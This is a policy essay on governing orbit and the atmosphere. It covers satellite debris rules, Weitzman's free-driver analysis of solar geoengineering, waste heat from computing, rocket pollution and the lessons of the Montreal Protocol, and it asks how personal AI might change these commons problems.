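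When satellite operators are warned of a possible collision, no binding international rule determines who should move. In 2019, ESA had to steer its Aeolus weather satellite away from a Starlink satellite after an email exchange with SpaceX broke down. SpaceX blamed a fault in its paging system. A 1972 convention makes countries liable for damage their satellites do to others in orbit, but only if they were at fault, and it is hard to prove where a small fragment came from.

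Penalties are rare and small. The FCC issued its first fine over space debris in 2023, when the television company Dish paid $150,000 for leaving an old satellite in the wrong orbit. Some operators comply without much pressure. About 80% of rocket bodies in low orbit now meet the five-year standard, heise reports. But another of Ostrom's conditions is that users pay in proportion to the risk they add, and no operator does. A country could also choose to license careless operators.

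The governance of orbit fails most clearly at giving the people affected a say. Boucher (2026) notes in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* that the first data centres would fly just below Canadian satellites. Canada bears some of the risk, but an American agency made the decision under American law. Part of the difficulty is that orbit has no clear group of users, since any country can join at any time and expect its share.

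The rules have also changed far more slowly than the plans. The FCC adopted its five-year limit in 2022, 44 years after Kessler and Cour-Palais published their warning, but took less than ten months to approve a million satellites. In July 2026 it voted unanimously to speed up satellite licensing, over objections from the House science committee.

### From a few operators to billions of AIs

A faithful AI would advise its principal to launch the extra satellite, just as it would advise Hardin's herder to buy another animal. If AIs also made satellites cheaper or better at avoiding collisions, more people could profit from launching them.

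Orbit today has far fewer users, though. A handful of firms and governments own most satellites, so they could negotiate with one another directly. SpaceX also has a reason for restraint, because it bears much of the damage its own satellites may cause. That reason would nearly disappear if a million people each owned one data centre in orbit. It might survive if people's AIs rented computing from a few large companies, because those companies would then be the users of orbit. Regulators would have to deal only with them, however many AIs they served.

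AIs could also respond to every collision warning immediately and agree on which satellite moves, perhaps with a small payment to the operator whose fuel is used. This would help with close approaches between working satellites but would do little to limit the total number of satellites.

Orbit is easier to govern than the stars in several ways. Every satellite is launched from the ground and stays within range of radar, and at low altitudes air drag clears some of the debris. Governments that can't agree on how many satellites to allow in orbit are unlikely to find it easier to agree on how to share galaxies, although they may take rules more seriously when more is at stake.

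The main spacefaring countries still have time to act on orbital data centres. SpaceX needs only one in place by 2033, and the four higher bands require another decision from the FCC. If the countries agreed on a fee or limit by then, it would apply to nearly all of the million satellites before launch.

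## What the shared atmosphere shows

Orbit has few users, but everyone who burns fuel or buys electricity uses the atmosphere. Its recent history includes a failure, the decades-long build-up of carbon dioxide, and a success, the repair of the ozone layer. Cheap ways of cooling the planet could now cause the opposite failure, in which one party does too much instead of everyone doing too little.

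### Everyone does too little

Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, spread evenly over ten countries, so that each bears $20. Acting alone, a country makes only the cuts that cost less than $20 a tonne, although the ten together would gain from every cut that costs less than $200. Economists call this free riding, because each country hopes to enjoy cuts that others pay for. If eight billion people shared the damage equally instead, each would bear about 2.5 millionths of a cent, so an AI serving one selfish person would almost never recommend a cut.

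The effects of delaying emissions cuts are hard to reverse. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Weitzman (2015) cites calculations that if all emissions suddenly stopped, about 70% of the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide since pre-industrial times would remain after 100 years, and about 40% after 1,000 years.

AI may ease this problem by making clean energy cheaper. Once a solar plant costs less than a coal plant, people will build it even if they don't care about anyone else. But making an action cheaper worsens the problem when other people don't want it done.

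### One party does too much

When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, sulphur from the volcano formed a haze high in the atmosphere that reflected sunlight and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. Aircraft could do the same on purpose by spraying sulphur into the stratosphere, the layer above most weather. This is the best-known form of solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Weitzman called solar geoengineering a "free-driver" problem because it costs so little that whoever wants the most of it can set the level for everyone.

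Suppose three countries with equal populations want different amounts of cooling. Country A wants 0.5°C, Country B wants 1°C, and Country C, where crops are failing in the heat, wants 2°C. Weitzman suggested treating a degree too much as three times as bad as a degree too little, because overcooling is more dangerous. The table gives each country's loss on that scale.

| Cooling | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Total loss |
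|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.5°C | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1°C | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2°C | 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 7.5 |

If nothing restrains C, it cools the planet by 2°C, and the other two cannot easily undo it. The total loss is then more than twice what it would be with no cooling. If too much cooling and too little were equally bad, the loss at 2°C would be only 2.5, and the three would be better off overall than with no cooling. The harm a free driver does therefore depends heavily on how dangerous overcooling is.

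Weitzman proposed an assembly in which countries vote according to their population. Raising the level of cooling would take three-quarters of the votes, and lowering it would take one-quarter. In the example, any increase needs all three countries, so A stops the cooling at 0.5°C, which is also where the total loss is smallest. Weitzman proved that such a rule always produces the best level if everyone agrees on how bad overcooling is relative to undercooling and the required majority matches that ratio. If overcooling were only twice as bad as undercooling, the right majority would be two-thirds.

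This kind of agreement might be easier to reach than an emissions treaty, because countries would not have to settle who pays before they vote. But C does better outside the assembly, and Weitzman admitted that he had no good answer to why a country would join.

The problem gets worse as more parties become able to act, because the most cooling anyone wants usually rises with the size of the group. Suppose people want 0.5°C of cooling on average, and their preferences follow a bell curve with about two-thirds of them within 0.5°C of that average. Among ten people, the person who wants the most cooling would want about 1.3°C. Among eight billion, that person would want about 3.7°C, which is more than half the cooling of an ice age.

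Weitzman assumed that nobody could easily reverse the cooling. If AI made it cheap to warm the planet again, perhaps by releasing powerful greenhouse gases, A could cancel C's cooling and C could respond with more particles. Weitzman expected anarchy in that case, with no predictable result. Even if the warming and cooling balanced on average, they would not restore the old rainfall pattern.

### The barriers that AI could lower

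Few actors could carry out stratospheric aerosol injection today. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, considered a programme that cools the planet by 1°C by the middle of the century, which they think is too fast to be sensible. It would need between one and ten million tonnes of sulphur a year and up to several hundred aircraft of a kind that doesn't yet exist. Companies in only about ten countries could build these aircraft, and those companies depend too much on their governments to defy them. Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China could carry out such a programme against strong opposition.

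Money is a smaller obstacle. Harvard SEAS's *Calculating solar geoengineering's technical costs* gives a 2018 estimate of $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year for the first 15 years. ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit* suggests $10 billion to $20 billion a year at full scale, and Horton and colleagues say tens of billions. The largest companies and the richest individuals might be able to afford even that.

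Opposition from other countries matters more. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* points out that a country acting alone would immediately face sanctions or even military strikes, while the benefits of cooling would take years to appear and would go to everyone. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a finding that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature.

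Capable personal AI could weaken these barriers by giving small groups the engineering skill that only a few aerospace companies now have. These groups might not even need large aircraft. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, considered whether private groups could use many small high-altitude balloons. If a million people each sent up 5.5 kilograms of sulphur dioxide a day, they would deliver about a million tonnes of sulphur a year, the low end of the range for cooling by 1°C. AI delegates that can bargain with the neighbours over traffic fumes could also recruit and organise a million volunteers. A government would find it much harder to track down all these people than to ground a fleet of aircraft.

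These volunteers might want to protect their homes from heat or flooding, and their AIs might correctly calculate that cooling would help. But a group in a hurry could do more damage than a well-run international programme. According to SRM360, cooling only one hemisphere would push the tropical rain belt towards the other, so a group that launched only from home could cause drought for people who had no part in the decision.

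AI would also speed up some kinds of preparation more than others. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* allows four to eight years for small outdoor experiments and four to eleven years to find out whether particles spread around the world as models predict. AI could shorten the modelling and the aircraft design, but it can't make the winds carry particles faster. People might therefore be able to act well before anyone knows what would happen. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, notes that temperatures could start to fall within months, while models still give conflicting results on whether some regions would become wetter or drier.

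Stopping a group that had been cooling the planet for decades would be dangerous too. If greenhouse gases had kept building up, the warming that the particles had held back would arrive rapidly. Governments that arrested the group might have to continue the cooling themselves.

### Start-ups, research money and bans

Private activity is still tiny. *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026) reports that Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2025 that its balloons had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide. The smallest programme that Horton and colleagues consider would need about 20 million times as much every year. After Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico, the Mexican government said it would ban the practice, and the company moved its launches to Nevada and California. The EPA demanded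 information in April 2025 and said in July that it was aware of the company's activities. Make Sunsets was still launching balloons in February 2026.

Stardust, a US-Israeli company, has more money and more scientists. It announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million for outdoor experiments. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) puts the figure at $75 million and reports that the company wants to sell to governments. The British research agency ARIA has also committed £57 million of public money to 26 projects, including a few small outdoor experiments where researchers can't answer an essential question with models.

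Harvard scientists gave up a planned balloon experiment in 2024 after Indigenous and environmental groups opposed a test flight over Sweden. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, halted a University of Washington test that sprayed salt particles over the sea. Researchers who need a community's consent have stopped while a company that sells credits has continued, which is a poor way to decide who experiments on a commons.

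Tennessee banned the release of such particles in 2024, and Florida followed in 2025. Poulin counts more than 44 proposed state bans on solar geoengineering, weather control or similar activities. Some proposals conflate the technology with "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory that aircraft trails contain poison. A state ban can prevent launches within the state, but particles released elsewhere can still drift in.

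Governments have proposed two resolutions on solar geoengineering at the United Nations Environment Assembly and adopted neither. *Weather sovereignty* (Kelkar, 2026) describes the United States and China as beginning to treat changes to the atmosphere as a matter of national security. That makes agreement harder between the two governments whose views matter most. Horton and colleagues want the two to start talking, and want poorer countries to have a real say in any rules that follow.

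There is still time for this. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, Kushnir (2026) wrote in December that the world had not decided whether to use the technology and would need better measuring tools for any decision. *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) offers officials four scenarios set in 2036 for testing possible rules.

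### The heat from everyone's machines

Even if people stopped emitting greenhouse gases, their machines would still warm the planet, because nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare this with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air, so waste heat adds little to warming so far.

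Suppose ten billion people each ran 200 kilowatts of machines, enough for about a hundred of today's most powerful AI chips and their cooling. Together the machines would use 2 × 10¹⁵ watts. That is 3.9 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, about the same heating as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives a warming of about 1.2°C. It leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which raise the warming from doubled carbon dioxide to about 3°C.

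At 2% growth a year, roughly the average since 1800, energy use would take about 230 years to reach this level. If AI-run industry doubled every year, it would take less than seven years. Each owner would bear only one ten-billionth of the warming from their own machines, so owners would have the same incentives as Hardin's herders.

Switching to nuclear or fusion power would avoid the carbon dioxide but not the heat. Solar power adds less, because the ground would have turned most of that sunlight into heat anyway. A panel warms the planet only to the extent that it is darker than what it covers. If the Earth reflects a share A of the sunlight and the panels reflect a share A_s, Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as

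Q = P × (A − A_s)/(1 − A_s),

where P is the power the panels absorb. The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight. If panels reflected 10% and turned everything they absorbed into electricity, supplying the 3.9 watts per square metre would add only 0.9 watts of heat.

Real panels have much less of an advantage. Panels that converted a quarter of the sunlight hitting them would have to cover a much larger area, and they would add about 3.1 watts of heat per square metre. In sunny places, they would cover slightly more land than Africa. Panels floating on the sea would add less heat, because dark water already absorbs nearly all the light that reaches it. Wind and hydroelectric power may add no direct heat, but it is unclear whether they could supply so much energy.

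People who wanted more computing than this could reflect some sunlight to offset their machines' heat, which would give them a reason to become free drivers. Or they could move the machines into space, where waste heat escapes without warming the Earth. Collecting sunlight in space and beaming the power down would not help, because machines on the ground would still turn it into heat. The computers themselves would have to be in space, as in SpaceX's plan for a million data centres, and that would put more pressure on orbital space.

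### Soot and metal in the stratosphere

Sending machines into space also pollutes the air they pass through. In 2023, Daniel Murphy and colleagues reported on particles that research aircraft had collected in the stratosphere. About 10% of the larger sulphuric acid particles contained aluminium and other metals from spacecraft that had burned up on re-entry. For several metals, including aluminium and lithium, more came from spacecraft than from meteors. The researchers expected the share of particles containing metals from spacecraft to reach as much as half within a few decades, and they did not know how this would affect the atmosphere.

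The main worry is that aluminium oxide can speed up reactions that destroy ozone, the gas that protects living things from ultraviolet light. José Ferreira and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminium oxide when it burns up, and that re-entries released about 17 tonnes of it in 2022. If a million satellites of that size each burned up after five years, they would release 6,000 tonnes a year, about 350 times the 2022 amount. The planned data centres would probably be heavier, though SpaceX may send some of them to disposal orbits instead.

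Rockets that burn kerosene also leave soot in the stratosphere, where it absorbs sunlight and stays for years because no rain washes it out. Christopher Maloney and colleagues modelled soot emissions of 10,000 tonnes a year, about ten times the level when they published in 2022. In their model, parts of the stratosphere warmed by up to 1.5°C, and the ozone layer over the northern hemisphere thinned. Murphy's team, by contrast, found the metals in actual samples.

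No treaty limits either kind of pollution, and launch companies bear almost none of the harm it does. Regulators could still act early, because only a few companies launch most of the world's satellites.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The ozone layer has been through one such crisis. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol first covered. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

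Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, only five years after the Montreal Protocol. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. Both problems involve gases that mix through the whole atmosphere and harm everyone, regardless of who released them. They differed mainly in who made the gases, what it took to replace them and what happened to countries that refused to join the treaties.

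A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter. Regulators could deal with those companies instead of the owners of a billion refrigerators. But carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, boilers and cement works in every country, and whole economies depend on selling fossil fuels.

Substitutes for CFCs were also cheap, and the large chemical companies expected to profit from selling them. The EPA estimated in the 1980s that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had taken part, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States, the largest producer, therefore had no reason to free ride. Its position was like that of a country in the ten-country example when a cut costs less than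 $20 a tonne.

Trade penalties gave countries a reason to join the ozone treaty. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later could not sell to them either, so refusing to join meant losing most of the market. Poorer countries got ten extra years to make the change and a fund to help pay for it. Climate treaties have had weaker penalties. The United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and Canada left it in 2011 without penalty. In 2026, the European Union began charging for the carbon emitted in making some imports, such as steel and cement, a step towards the ozone treaty's approach.

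The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China without inspecting every factory. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

Solar geoengineering resembles CFCs in some ways. Few companies could build the aircraft, instruments could detect a large amount of sulphur in the stratosphere, and restricting it would not require most governments to stop anything they now do. Trade penalties would deter a country that depends on exports, but they would have less effect on a scattered group of people whose machines made most of what they needed. Waste heat would be harder to limit because it has as many sources as carbon dioxide, and the only alternative to releasing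 it on Earth is to move machines off the planet.

Personal AI could take away the advantage regulators have when there are few producers. If anyone's machines could make balloons, rockets or banned chemicals from local materials, regulators would face billions of small producers. They could still try to control something that remained scarce, such as advanced chips or the factories that make them. A limit on stratospheric cooling would be easiest to enforce if governments agreed on it while only about ten countries can build the aircraft.
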